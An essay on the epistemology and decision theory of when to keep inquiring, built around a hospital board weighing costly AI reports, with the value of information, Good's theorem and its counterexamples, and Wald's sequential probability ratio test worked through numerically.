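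### Counting the windows of the Chrysler Building

Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, resists the idea that such limits belong outside the theory of knowledge. Suppose you have an hour to count the windows of the Chrysler Building from the street outside Grand Central Station. A familiar norm of belief permits you to believe anything for which you have excellent evidence, which here includes facts about hundreds of passers-by. A norm of inquiry requires you to do what is necessary to answer your question. You can't count accurately while studying the crowd, so the norm of inquiry forbids you to form beliefs that the norm of belief permits.

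Friedman argues that these norms are of the same kind. Both concern how to get knowledge, and Friedman asks, "What's so special about the moment of belief formation?" If the norms are of the same kind, they contradict each other.

The usual reply is that norms of belief and norms of inquiry address different questions. Falbo's *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?* (2023) argues that norms of inquiry are practical rather than distinctively epistemic, and David Thorstad's *Inquiry and the epistemic* (2021) also defends separating them from norms of belief. On this view, your belief about a passer-by would be well founded, but forming it would be a poor use of the hour. This seems the better description, and it suits the board's problem. A board can be right about whether the evidence justifies 0.96 and still be wrong about whether to spend another afternoon on it.

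Thorstad's answer to the second question starts from the fact that people have limited time, memory and attention, so each inquiry leaves less for the others. *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)*, Thorstad's summary of this theory, says that an inquiry is right if it promotes the most value, which Thorstad would assess by expected value given the evidence. This standard is close to the net value of the board's decision, except that Thorstad also counts knowledge and understanding as valuable in themselves. *Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)* adds that a good theory should favour quick thinking about small matters and slow thinking about important ones, other things being equal.

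In Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, Alexandra Peláez objects that this leaves out what makes an inquiry good as an inquiry. Looking into a conspiracy theory may be a waste of time, but a person can still do it well or badly, depending on how they treat sources and counterevidence. Thorstad replies that the theory can allow for such standards because they do not settle whether anyone ought to inquire. This distinction is useful when a board has reopened a question, since the board can be criticized for reopening it at all or for handling it carelessly.

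### Do higher stakes take knowledge away?

Jason Stanley's *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) begins with stories about a bank. In the first, Hannah and her wife Sarah drive past on a Friday, meaning to deposit their pay, and see long queues. Hannah says she knows the bank will be open tomorrow, because it was open when she went on a Saturday two weeks ago. Nothing much depends on whether it is. In the second, they have a bill coming due and almost no money in the account. Sarah points out that banks change their hours, and Hannah admits that she does not know. Stanley thinks Hannah is right both times, even though her evidence about the bank's hours is much the same.

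Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defend a principle that would explain this. As Woodard quotes it, a person knows something only if they are "rational to do whatever [they are] rational to do on the assumption" that it is true. If the second Hannah could assume that the bank will be open, she should go home. But she should go in and ask, so by this principle she does not know that it will be open.

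The same contrast can arise in the board's case. If the protocol has a 0.96 probability of working and harm counts as a loss of 100, adopting it is worth 92 and a third report is not worth getting, so the board should adopt it at once. The board should do the same if it could assume that the protocol works, so it passes the test.

Now suppose that harm would cost 1,000. Adopting is worth 0.96 × 100 − 0.04 × 1,000 = 56. If the board instead buys a third report and adopts only if it is favourable, there is a 0.768 chance that it adopts a protocol that works and a 0.008 chance that it adopts one that harms:

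0.768 × 100 − 0.008 × 1,000 − 4 = 64.8

This board should ask again, even though it would adopt the protocol at once if it could assume that the protocol works. By Fantl and McGrath's principle, the board therefore does not know that the protocol works, though a board with the same two reports and less to lose might know it.

Everyone can agree that the second board needs more evidence before it *acts*. Even without the option of another report, the probability above which adopting beats declining rises from 0.5 to about 0.91. The dispute is about whether the board also needs more evidence to *know*. In Jessica Brown's counterexample, which Woodard discusses, a surgeon knows that the left kidney is the one to remove but must still check the chart before operating. On this view, the stakes change what it is rational to do but not what someone knows.

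This reply seems more plausible. Otherwise the board could lose its knowledge of the protocol when a lawyer called to say that damages had gone up. Friedman also cites Jennifer Nagel's suggestion of another explanation for the bank stories, which is that readers picture the worried Hannah as still deliberating, and so as not yet believing that the bank will be open. In that case she does not know it either, and the size of the bill affects her knowledge only through her state of mind.

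Woodard offers a compromise in which people who know something are permitted to act on it but not required to. This works for optional checks. But the surgeon is not permitted to skip the chart, so anyone who thinks the surgeon knows has to reject this weaker principle too.

### Levi on giving up a full belief

No report can lower the probability of a full belief, so Levi needed a separate account of how people give such beliefs up. He developed it at length in *The Fixation of Belief and Its Undoing* (1991). He held that giving up a full belief needs a justification. The thought "we might be wrong" is not enough alone, because a full belief already rules out the possibility of error.

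Levi allowed two main justifications for reopening a settled question. The first is a contradiction. Suppose the board routinely trusts its ward monitoring, and a monitoring report indicates that the protocol is harming patients. The board now believes two things that cannot both be true. It can give up its belief in the protocol, the monitoring report, or both, and Levi said it should choose the option that loses the least informational value.

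The second reason to reopen a settled question is a rival theory worth considering. Someone might suggest that the protocol succeeded in its trials only because the trial wards had extra nurses. The board is certain that this is false, but the theory would explain a lot if it were true, so the board may move to a position that does not rule it out and then investigate. This is odd, because the board risks giving up what it believes is true to consider what it believes is false. But without a step like this, nobody could fairly consider a theory they had already rejected.

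Peirce wrote in 1868 that a person who comes to doubt a belief in the course of study has "a positive reason for it", and Levi agrees that doubting on principle is idle. But in Peirce's 1877 account, inquiry begins only when somebody feels a doubt, whereas Levi thinks people should decide whether they have good reason to reopen the question, whatever they feel. If the monitoring contradicts the protocol and nobody on the board is troubled, Levi would still require the board to reconsider, even though no inquiry has begun by Peirce's account.

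### A challenge that brings no new evidence

The member who asked to review everything again has shown the board no contradiction and offered no rival theory, so Levi would leave the question closed. Peirce would too, unless the request makes someone really doubt the answer. Under Thorstad's test, the question also stays closed at the original stakes, because another report costs 4 and cannot change the decision. Woodard would permit a check but would not normally require one. Friedman would permit one if the board first suspends judgement and its evidence is not too strong to allow that. None of them gives the member a right to insist on reopening the question, though a board can grant that right in its rules.

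This assumes that the board learns nothing from the request. If the member is a cautious doctor who has never asked for a second look before, the request may be evidence. An AI's reply to "are you sure?" isn't evidence in the same way, because the AI will produce another answer whether or not the first was wrong.

Suppose instead that the member says, "The second report reads a lot like the first." This is evidence about how well the board reasoned, not about the protocol. Philosophers call it higher-order evidence. Palmira, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check*, argues that we ought to double-check *whenever* we get such evidence. That looks too strong as advice about what to do all things considered. If the two reports are the same report, the probability is 0.857. If harm would mean a loss of 100, the board would still adopt at 0.857, so finding out is worth very little.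 If harm would mean a loss of 1,000, adopting at 0.857 is worth about −57, so even with only a 10% chance of a duplicate, finding out is worth up to 5.7.

Levi's theory is poorly suited to challenges to where a belief came from. He held that people have to justify changes to their full beliefs, but not the full beliefs they already have, so learning that a belief had a poor origin is not by itself a reason to give it up. Here it is better to ask, as Peirce did, whether the belief would survive our learning where it came from.

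The member might also say that harm, if it happened, would be ten times worse than the board had assumed. Stanley would say that the board may then no longer know that the protocol works. Brown could say that the board still knows this but should ask for another report anyway. Thorstad's test also supports asking for the report, since 64.8 is more than 56. But a board that fully believes there is no harm would multiply the new figure by 0 and carry on, so the board has good reason to act on 0.96 rather than round it up to 1.

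## How much one more piece of information is worth

A report is worth something to the hospital board only if it might change what the board does. Otherwise the board pays 4 and learns something about the protocol, but makes the same decision it would have made without the report.

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something first, before subtracting the cost of learning it:

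value of a report = Σ P(report) × (value of the best choice after that report) − (value of the best choice now)

The Σ is a sum over every report that might arrive. The formula gives the value of *perfect* information if the report always reveals the truth, and of *imperfect* information if the report can be wrong, as the AI's can.

With perfect information, the board would adopt the protocol in the 60% of cases where it works and decline it in the rest, for an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60. Acting now is worth 20, so perfect information adds 40.

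One ordinary report has a 0.56 chance of being favourable, in which case the board adopts and can expect 71.4. Otherwise the board declines and gets 0. The expected value is 0.56 × 71.4 + 0.44 × 0 = 40, so the report adds 20. It costs 4, which leaves the board with 36.

All of that 20 comes from the unfavourable reports. Out of 100 protocols like this one, 44 get an unfavourable report. By declining those 44, the board avoids 32 harmful protocols and gives up 12 that would have worked. The net gain is (32 − 12) × 100 = 2,000, or 20 for each of the 100 protocols.

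The same sums at other starting probabilities look like this:

| Probability that it works | Deciding now | Perfect information adds | One report adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.857 | 71 | 14 | 0 |
| 0.96 | 92 | 4 | 0 |

The board can use the column for perfect information as an easy test, because no report or series of reports can be worth more than perfect information. At 0.96, perfect information is worth 4, which is the price of a single fallible report, so the board can stop without calculating anything else. (Calculating also takes time and effort, which "How a reasoner limits its own thinking, and how language models do it" discusses.) The test can only show when to stop. At 0.857, perfect information is worth 14, which isn't enough to determine whether the board should go on.

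### Why free evidence never hurts on average

If reports cost nothing, the board never does worse, in expectation, by asking for one more. Philosophers usually credit this theorem to the statistician I. J. Good, who published a three-page proof in 1967, but several people proved it earlier. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces it through Leonard Savage's 1954 book on statistics to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Warsaw logician. Frank Ramsey had also proved it, in a note published sixty years after his death as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

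Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer's puzzle about betting on a horse called Eclipse. Suppose Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey is riding, and another given everything else we know. If each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, why should we use the second to bet? Good answered that we expect to bet better with the second than with the first.

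The proof takes a few lines. Let *h* stand for a possible state of the world, *a* for a choice, *e* for a report and *u*(*a*, *h*) for the payoff. Define

*f*(*a*, *e*) = Σ *P*(*h*) × *P*(*e* | *h*) × *u*(*a*, *h*), adding up over every *h*

This is what choice *a* contributes to the expected value through the cases in which report *e* arrives. Then:

- Deciding now is worth the total of *f*(*a*\*, *e*) over all reports, where *a*\* is the best single choice.
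- Looking first is worth the total of the *largest f*(*a*, *e*) for each report, because the board can choose again after each one.
- For every report, the largest *f*(*a*, *e*) is at least as big as *f*(*a*\*, *e*). So the second total is at least as big as the first.

The second total is strictly bigger if some possible report would make *a*\* no longer the best choice. For the board, adopting contributes 40 through favourable reports and −20 through unfavourable ones. The board gets the sum, 20, if it decides now, but it can replace the −20 with 0 if it reads the report first.

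Ramsey proved this by plotting the value of a decision against the probability behind it and showing that the curve bends upwards. Evidence splits the board's 0.6 into a 56% chance of 0.857 and a 44% chance of 0.273. Because the curve bends upwards, the weighted average of the values at those two probabilities is at least the value at 0.6. For the board, the average is 40 and the value at 0.6 is 20.

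The theorem concerns only what the board should expect before it asks, and the evidence it receives may not help. Pettigrew (2024) stresses in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* that true evidence can still mislead. In 12 cases out of 100, an unfavourable report will make the board turn down a protocol that works, and the board will regret having asked.

It also rests on several assumptions:

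- The evidence is free, in time as well as money.
- Exactly one of the possible reports will arrive, and it will be true that it arrived.
- The board will update by Bayes' rule, and is sure that it will.
- Asking changes neither the world nor the options.
- The board has a single probability for each claim, and maximizes expected value.

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz puts "proved" in quotation marks and calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false". That criticism is fair against anyone who forgets the theorem's assumptions.

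The first assumption is easy to drop, because the board can subtract the cost. Pettigrew points out that the same method lets us compare gathering evidence with any other use of the time.

The second is more dangerous when the source is a conversation. In an example of Pettigrew's, a handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. You may take a gamble that pays 3 if it is teal and loses 2 if it isn't. You should refuse, because the gamble is worth −1/3 on average. But you can first ask the owner, who will truthfully say "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. If you merely rule out the colour that the owner left out, then after either answer you think teal has a probability of one half and you take the gamble. Reasoning this way, you are certain to accept a bad bet after asking, even though the answer is free and true.

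The problem disappears if you know how the owner chooses what to say, because "teal or ochre" then means ochre. You gamble only when the owner says "rose or teal", and asking is worth 1/3. Likewise, when an AI tells the board that a trial found fewer infections, the board should update on the fact that the AI *chose to mention* that trial, which is weaker evidence if the AI would have left out an unfavourable one.

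The third assumption fails for people who know their own weaknesses. If the members expect a fluent report to sway them more than it should, they could reasonably refuse to read it, even if it were free.

### Boards that would refuse a free report

Giving up the last assumption causes more disagreement, because some philosophers think it is rational to do without it.

*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow 2019) illustrates the best-known reason with a lottery of 100 tickets. You can take $1,000 whatever your ticket, or a gamble that pays $2,000 on ten tickets, nothing on one, and $1,000 on the other 89. Many people take the sure $1,000. But if those 89 tickets pay nothing under both options, many of the same people switch to the gamble. No expected-utility maximizer can do this, however they value money, because the 89 tickets pay the same under either option and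 so shouldn't affect the choice. Yet the switch doesn't look crazy, since taking the gamble means giving up a guarantee only in the first case.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has a theory that permits these preferences. You start with the value of the worst outcome and add each possible improvement multiplied by *r*(*x*), where *x* is the probability of getting at least that much. If *r*(*x*) = *x*, this is ordinary expected value. Campbell-Moore and Salow mostly use *r*(*x*) = *x*², which gives improvements less weight and so makes the worst case count for more.

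Suppose that the hospital board reasons this way and starts at a probability of 0.5. Adopting is worth −100 + 0.5² × 200 = −50, so it declines, and gets 0. Someone then offers it a free report. The board knows that a favourable one would raise the probability to 0.8, and that adopting would then be worth −100 + 0.8² × 200 = 28, so it would adopt. Seen from now, accepting the report therefore means a 10% chance of −100, a 50% chance of 0 and a 40% chance of 100:

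−100 + 0.9² × 100 + 0.4² × 100 = −3

That is less than 0, so the board refuses a report that an ordinary board would value at 30. Buchak (2010) accepts conclusions of this kind in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*. The possible gains from good evidence may not make up for the risk of misleading evidence.

One reply is that the board could promise itself to decline regardless of the report's contents, so that reading it would do no harm. But Campbell-Moore and Salow observe that this rescues the theorem only "somewhat trivially", because a board that has promised to ignore a report gains nothing by reading it. Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs reject the theory outright, arguing that only expected-utility maximizers are rational. Buchak holds in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that their arguments fail.

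It is simpler for a hospital board to build its caution into the payoffs. If its members think harming patients is much worse than helping them is good, they can count harm as −300. At a probability of 0.5 they would still decline, but a free report would now be worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 10, so they would read it. This won't satisfy everyone, because no choice of payoffs reproduces the lottery preferences. But a board would find it hard to justify to a patient's family that it refused a free report because the report might persuade it.

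The other departure is to give up single probabilities. People often feel that their evidence supports only a range, such as "between 0.3 and 0.9", and a cautious rule is then to judge each option by its worst expected value across that range. People who follow this rule will sometimes pay to avoid free evidence. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld asked in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008) whether doing so could ever be rational.

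The hospital board could be willing to pay to avoid free information. Suppose it is sure that the new protocol has a 0.6 probability of being better than the old one. The AI offers a free summary of a blinded trial, as accurate as its other reports, that will show whether patients did better in arm A or arm B. Nobody knows which arm got the new protocol, and the board refuses to put any probability on it. If the summary favours arm A, the probability that the new protocol is better becomes 0.857 if arm A got it and 0.273 if arm A got the old one, so the board's single estimate of 0.6 widens to the whole range between those figures. The same happens if the summary favours arm B. With either result, the worst expected value of adopting the protocol is about −45, so the board declines. Adopting was worth 20 before the summary, so the board would pay up to 20 not to see it.

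This seems absurd, since anyone sensible would read the summary, notice that it is uninformative without the key, and carry on. In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Steele and Bradley (2016) prefer rules that *permit* people to avoid free evidence over rules that require them to avoid it. Isaac Levi's rule for ranges of probability, for example, allows any option that is best on at least one probability in the range. After reading the summary, the board may therefore still adopt. That is an improvement, but the board may also decline and lose 20 for no reason.

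### When one report is worth nothing and two are not

With ordinary probabilities, suppose the board has received one favourable report and its probability is now 0.857. Another favourable report would raise it to 0.96, and an unfavourable one would return it to 0.6. The board would adopt in either case, so the next report is worth exactly 0.

Two *unfavourable* reports would lower the probability that the protocol works to 0.273, which is low enough to make declining the better choice. The chance of getting two is about 0.126, made up of 0.034 where the protocol works and 0.091 where it harms. Declining in those cases saves (0.091 − 0.034) × 100 ≈ 5.7, so a pair of reports is worth about 5.7 even though a single report is worth nothing.

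The pair is worth buying only if the board buys one piece of evidence first and stops if it is favourable. Buying both outright costs 8, which is more than they are worth. Buying them in turn, the board pays for the second only in the 2/7 of cases where the first is unfavourable, so the expected cost is 4 + 4 × 2/7 ≈ 5.1, which leaves an expected profit of about 0.6. The one-step rule considers only the value of the next single piece of evidence, so it would have the board stop at 0.857 and miss this profit, though the loss here is small. "Thresholds for stopping when evidence arrives in sequence" covers how far ahead the board has to look in general.

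The value of a single report depends on its accuracy in a similar way. Suppose the starting probability is again 0.6 and the report is right with probability *q*. An unfavourable report makes the board decline only if *q* is above 0.6, and from there the report is worth 100*q* − 60. Raising the accuracy from 0.5, which is a coin toss, to 0.6 therefore adds nothing, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 10.

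The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under fairly general conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. As *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* explains, free information never has negative value, so unless it is useless, its marginal value must rise over some range. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption, which Peirce made in his economy of research, that the first bit of inquiry yields the most for the effort.

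The result has exceptions. A board at exactly 0.5 is indifferent between adopting and declining, so a report is worth something as soon as *q* is above one half. The result also depends on how we measure the amount of information. If the AI reveals the truth with probability *x* and otherwise returns nothing, its report is worth 40*x* to the board at 0.6, so any *x* above zero has value. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows that one natural way of measuring the amount of information gives diminishing returns throughout, while another almost never does.

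Economists have also studied when the original result holds. Radner and Stiglitz assumed a finite number of states and possible signals. *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* replaces that assumption with more general conditions. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a condition that depends only on the source of information. When it is met, the first small amount of information is worthless to everyone, whatever they care about.

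Someone using an AI risks stopping too early if they judge a line of inquiry by its first answer. A member of the board might ask one vague question, find that the answer makes no difference, and conclude that asking is pointless. But that answer may simply have been too weak to move anyone who already leaned one way, and a careful question, or three, could still be worth a good deal.

### Which choice can be undone

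The analysis so far covers a board that chooses only once. Often the board can choose again later, and then the value of information depends on which choices it can reverse.

Suppose that one more report, as accurate as the others, will arrive free in a year, and that the first year accounts for a tenth of the protocol's total benefit or harm. Suppose too that the board can reconsider if it declines the protocol but can't undo adopting it, perhaps because adoption means rebuilding the ward.

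A board that waits a year can read the report before deciding whether to adopt, so waiting is worth nine tenths of 40, or 36, compared with 20 for adopting now. If the board had to adopt in a year regardless of the report, waiting would be worth only nine tenths of 20, or 18. The remaining 18 is the value of keeping the choice open while information is on its way. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher identified this "quasi-option value" in 1974, writing about the development of natural areas. Claude Henry showed independently in the same year that people commit irreversibly too often when they replace uncertain payoffs with their averages, as an analyst would by comparing 20 with 18 and recommending adopting now.

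Now suppose the board can reverse either choice, while the evidence and the probabilities stay the same. If it adopts today, it gets a tenth of 20 in the first year, reads the report, and keeps the protocol only if the report is favourable. That is worth 2 + 36 = 38, which is more than waiting is worth, so the board should adopt at once.

The calculation reverses when *waiting* is the choice that can't be undone. Suppose the board can withdraw the protocol in a year, but the grant for training the nurses lapses tonight and won't come back. Adopting is then worth 38, and declining is worth 0 because the board couldn't adopt the protocol later even if the evidence favoured it. The board should adopt even at a probability of 0.3, when it thinks the protocol will probably do harm. It would lose 4 on average in the first year, but the right to continue after a favourable report is worth 9.

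Keeping options open doesn't always mean waiting, so the board has to ask which choice seems to close off the other, and whether it really does.

People also overestimate how easily they will change course. The value of 38 for adopting now assumed that the board would withdraw the protocol after an unfavourable report. If the probability of that is *w*, adopting now is worth 20 + 18*w*, which is more than the 36 from waiting only when *w* is above about 0.89. Judging by the American intensive care units that continued tight glucose control after NICE-SUGAR, *w* is probably much lower. But a board that declines may never reopen the question either, which would count against waiting.

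### What the board already knows

The board in these examples knows nothing about the protocol except what the AI reports. Real boards have members who have read things. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, therefore separate the value of an AI's information alone from its value on top of what the human knows:

*v*(AI | human) = *v*(AI and human together) − *v*(human alone)

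Suppose the board starts at 0.6 and its chief physician is about to give an opinion as accurate as one of the AI's reports, with independent errors. Either one alone is worth 20. Together they are worth 23.2, because the board would decline only if both were unfavourable. The AI's report therefore adds 3.2, which is less than the 4 it costs. If the AI is only summarizing the trial that the physician has read, its report adds nothing.

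Two pieces of information can also be worth more together than separately. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in a thousand. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. After one alarm, the patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill. After two independent alarms, the chance is 83.1%. If treatment needs a probability above one half, the two alarms are worth a lot together even though either is worthless alone. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of the AI's added value to its value alone can be any number from zero upwards.

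This makes an AI's benchmark scores a poor guide to whether a particular board should consult it, because an AI may improve by getting better at what the physician already does well. Amin and colleagues measure the overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has. They argue that this share stays roughly constant as models improve, provided the models keep drawing from the same pool, because a better model picks up familiar and unfamiliar evidence in about the same proportions. This is a theoretical result about random draws, and it would fail if, for example, the hospital gave the AI monitoring data that nobody on the board had looked at.

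A free report can make a board worse off only if the board ignores how much the report overlaps with what it already knows. Suppose harm would mean a loss of 1,000 and the AI merely repeats the physician's one favourable trial. A board that counts the trial twice will adopt when it should decline. Amin and colleagues find that when the overlap is moderate, a weak AI leads people who double-count to decide worse, but a strong enough one still helps them. When the overlap is high, these people do best if either they or the AI decides alone.

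If the board asks "Should we adopt the protocol?", the AI may go over the same trials that the members have read. The board is more likely to get a report worth 4 if it tells the AI what the members have read and asks what else bears on the question.

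## Thresholds for stopping when evidence arrives in sequence

A board that gets reports one at a time can decide after each whether to ask for another. It needs a rule for how strongly the evidence must favor one option before it stops asking.

Statisticians found such a rule during the Second World War. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* traces it to a question that reached the economists Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group. The Navy compared two designs of shell by firing them in pairs, and the standard method fixed the number of firings in advance, even if one design was obviously winning long before the end. The solution came from Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. (Alan Turing had developed something similar at Bletchley Park to test whether Enigma messages were connected, but that stayed secret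 until the 1980s.)

### Wald's test, step by step

The test tracks a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the reports so far if the protocol works divided by their probability if it harms.

1. The ratio starts at 1.
2. A favourable report multiplies it by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and an unfavourable report divides it by 4.
3. The board adopts once the ratio reaches an upper boundary *B*, declines once it falls to a lower boundary *A*, and otherwise asks for another report.

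With reports like these, the ratio depends only on the lead, which is the number of favourable reports minus the number of unfavourable ones. A lead of two gives a ratio of 16, whether the count is 2–0 or 5–3.

The boundaries determine how often the board errs. Call the probability of adopting a harmful protocol *α* and the probability of declining a working one *β*. Any series of reports that takes the ratio to *B* is at least *B* times as probable if the protocol works. Adding up all such series, the board is at least *B* times as likely to adopt a working protocol as a harmful one, so 1 − *β* is at least *B* × *α*. The same argument applies at the lower boundary. Treating both as equalities gives Wald's approximations:

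*B* ≈ (1 − *β*)/*α* and *A* ≈ *β*/(1 − *α*)

If the board will accept a 5% chance of each error, *B* is 19 and *A* is 1/19. But its ratio can only be 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, so it passes 19 at 64, a lead of three, and the real error rate is 1.5%. If the board sets *B* at 16 and *A* at 1/16 instead, the ratio lands exactly on the boundary and the approximations become exact. MIT's *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) solves the two equations for this case:

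*α* = (1 − *A*)/(*B* − *A*) = (15/16)/(255/16) = 1/17 ≈ 5.9%

By symmetry, *β* is also 5.9%.

By Wald's identity, the average final lead equals the average change per report multiplied by the average number of reports. If the protocol works, the board finishes at +2 sixteen times in seventeen and at −2 once, so the average final lead is 30/17 ≈ 1.76. Each report adds 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. The board therefore needs 1.76/0.6 ≈ 2.94 reports on average, and the same number if the protocol harms.

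Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer reports on average in either state, even if it uses more in the other. If the board instead ordered five reports and followed the majority, it would err about as often (5.8%) but would always use five reports.

### Letting the stakes set the boundaries

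Wald's test leaves the board to choose its error rates, and the usual 5% is only a convention. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, derived the boundaries from the costs of a wrong action and of further sampling. At each stage the decision maker either acts or takes one more observation, whichever has the lower expected cost. The two approaches are closely related, since Wald and Wolfowitz (1950) report in *Bayes Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* that their 1948 proof relied on a property of these Bayesian solutions.

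The board can solve its problem by working backwards from the points where it would certainly stop. At a lead of +2, the probability is 0.96 and even perfect information would be worth only 4, the price of one report, so the board should adopt, for an expected 92. At −3, the probability is 0.023 and perfect information would be worth 2.3, less than a report's price, so the board should decline. The choice at −2 is still in doubt, but we can assume for now that the board declines there too.

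Write *V*₊, *V*₀ and *V*₋ for the values of asking again at leads of +1, 0 and −1. The next report is favourable with probability 5/7, 0.56 and 4/11 respectively, so:

*V*₊ = −4 + 5/7 × 92 + 2/7 × *V*₀

*V*₀ = −4 + 0.56 × *V*₊ + 0.44 × *V*₋

*V*₋ = −4 + 4/11 × *V*₀ + 7/11 × 0

Substituting the first and third into the second gives *V*₀ = 28.8 + 0.32 × *V*₀, so *V*₀ = 28.8/0.68 ≈ 42.35. The other values follow:

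| Lead | Probability that it works | Stop now | Ask again |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.96 | 92 | 88.5 |
| +1 | 0.857 | 71.4 | 73.8 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 20 | 42.35 |
| −1 | 0.273 | 0 | 11.4 |
| −2 | 0.086 | 0 | −1.1 |

Asking again at −2 loses 1.1, so the guess was right, and the best rule is to stop when either side leads by two. Calculating from the error rate gives the same answer. The gross value is 0.6 × 16/17 × 100 − 0.4 × 1/17 × 100 ≈ 54.12, and subtracting 2.94 × 4 ≈ 11.76 for the reports leaves 42.35.

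The one-step rule stops at +1, because no single report can change the decision there (see "How much one more piece of information is worth"). At −1 it asks again, because the next report is worth 4/11 × 20 ≈ 7.3. Its value therefore satisfies

*V*₀ = −4 + 0.56 × 71.43 + 0.44 × (−4 + 4/11 × *V*₀)

which gives 34.24/0.84 ≈ 40.76. Here is how it compares with the alternatives:

| Rule | Wrong decisions | Average reports | Net value |
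|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt at once | 40% | 0 | 20 |
| Buy one report and follow it | 20% | 1 | 36 |
| Buy three and follow the majority | 10.4% | 3 | 37.6 |
| One-step rule | 12.4% | 1.71 | 40.76 |
| Stop at a lead of two | 5.9% | 2.94 | 42.35 |
| Stop at a lead of three | 1.5% | 4.85 | 39.1 |

The board loses 1.6 by looking only one step ahead, which is not much. It loses more, 3.3, if it insists on an error rate below 5%, because that seemingly more rigorous rule requires a lead of three.

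What the board has already spent doesn't affect where it should stop. A board that has reached 0.857 after nine reports should ask again, just like one that got there after a single report, because the money for the earlier reports is gone either way. The reason the reports stopped coming doesn't affect the final choice either. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, shows that the stopping rule drops out of Bayes' rule, since it multiplies the probability of the observed data by the same factor in every state. This requires the board to see every report. (An adviser who chooses when to stop can still influence the board, as "When the adviser gains from an early end" explains.)

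### Cheaper reports and higher stakes

If we keep everything else the same and change the price of a report, the boundaries move like this:

| Cost per report | Adopt at a lead of | Decline at a lead of | Average reports | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | −3 | 4.85 | 53.6 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 | 3.72 | 49.2 |
| 4 | +2 | −2 | 2.94 | 42.35 |
| 6 | +1 | −2 | 1.71 | 37.3 |
| 12 | +1 | −1 | 1 | 28 |
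| 25 | adopt at once | – | 0 | 20 |

The boundaries are uneven in some rows because the board starts out leaning towards adoption, so it needs less evidence to adopt than to decline.

Multiplying every payoff by four has the same effect on the boundaries as dividing the cost by four. Raising only one payoff moves them by different amounts. If the loss from harm were 1,000 instead of 100, the board should adopt only at a lead of four, where the probability is 0.997, but it should still decline at −2. It would then need 4.95 reports on average, and the net value would be 35.0.

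Heesen (2013), in *How Much Evidence Should One Collect?*, solves the same model for a scientist who starts at 0.5 and loses *β* by reaching either wrong conclusion. (This *β* is a loss, not Wald's error rate.) The stopping point depends on the ratio of *β* to the cost of a report. With reports that are right 80% of the time, the scientist should wait for a lead of two if that ratio is between 13.75 and 43.85. The board's ratio is 100/4 = 25, which is within that range. Whatever the accuracy of the reports, the scientist should collect at most one if the ratio is 13 or less, and should never wait for a lead above four if it is 100 or less.

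Heesen concludes that only the most important propositions merit extensive investigation. That seems right when a question has two possible answers and fresh evidence keeps arriving. But a board also has to discover which questions to ask, and in Heesen's model, the question is already given.

The best number of reports to get rises and then falls as the reports become more accurate, so a better AI can justify a shorter conversation. The board shouldn't consult an AI that is right 60% of the time. It should get an average of 2.94 reports from one that is right 80% of the time, but only about 1.5 from one that is right 95% of the time.

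### When the evidence stays balanced

Suppose the board has received ten reports, five on each side. Its probability is back at 0.6, so under the rule above it should ask for an eleventh as if it had just begun. Most people would feel, often correctly, that something has changed by then.

*Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) shows that the best threshold for stopping depends on whether the decision maker knows how much better the right option is. If they know this and are unsure only which option is better, a long tie in the evidence is just noise, and the threshold stays constant. If they don't know the size of the difference either, a long tie suggests that the options are about equally good, so there is little to gain from choosing correctly and it makes sense to stop.

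In the board's case, suppose there is also a 20% chance that the protocol makes no difference, so that adopting it is worth 0 and each report is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. The other 80% is divided between working and harming in the same proportions as before. At the start, one report is worth 16. After three favourable and three unfavourable reports, the probability of no difference is 49% and another report is worth 10. These figures are 70% and 6 after five of each, and 85% and 3 after seven of each. Another report is then worth less than it costs, so if the reports are still tied, the board should stop asking and choose.

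In the general model of Fudenberg and colleagues, the boundary eventually shrinks to zero, roughly in proportion to one over the time spent, though it need not fall steadily. As evidence accumulates, further evidence also changes the estimates less, which is a second reason to stop. Greater uncertainty at the start justifies longer deliberation. People should spend longer choosing between two houses than between two lunches, even if the difference in value turns out to be the same, because houses vary more in value.

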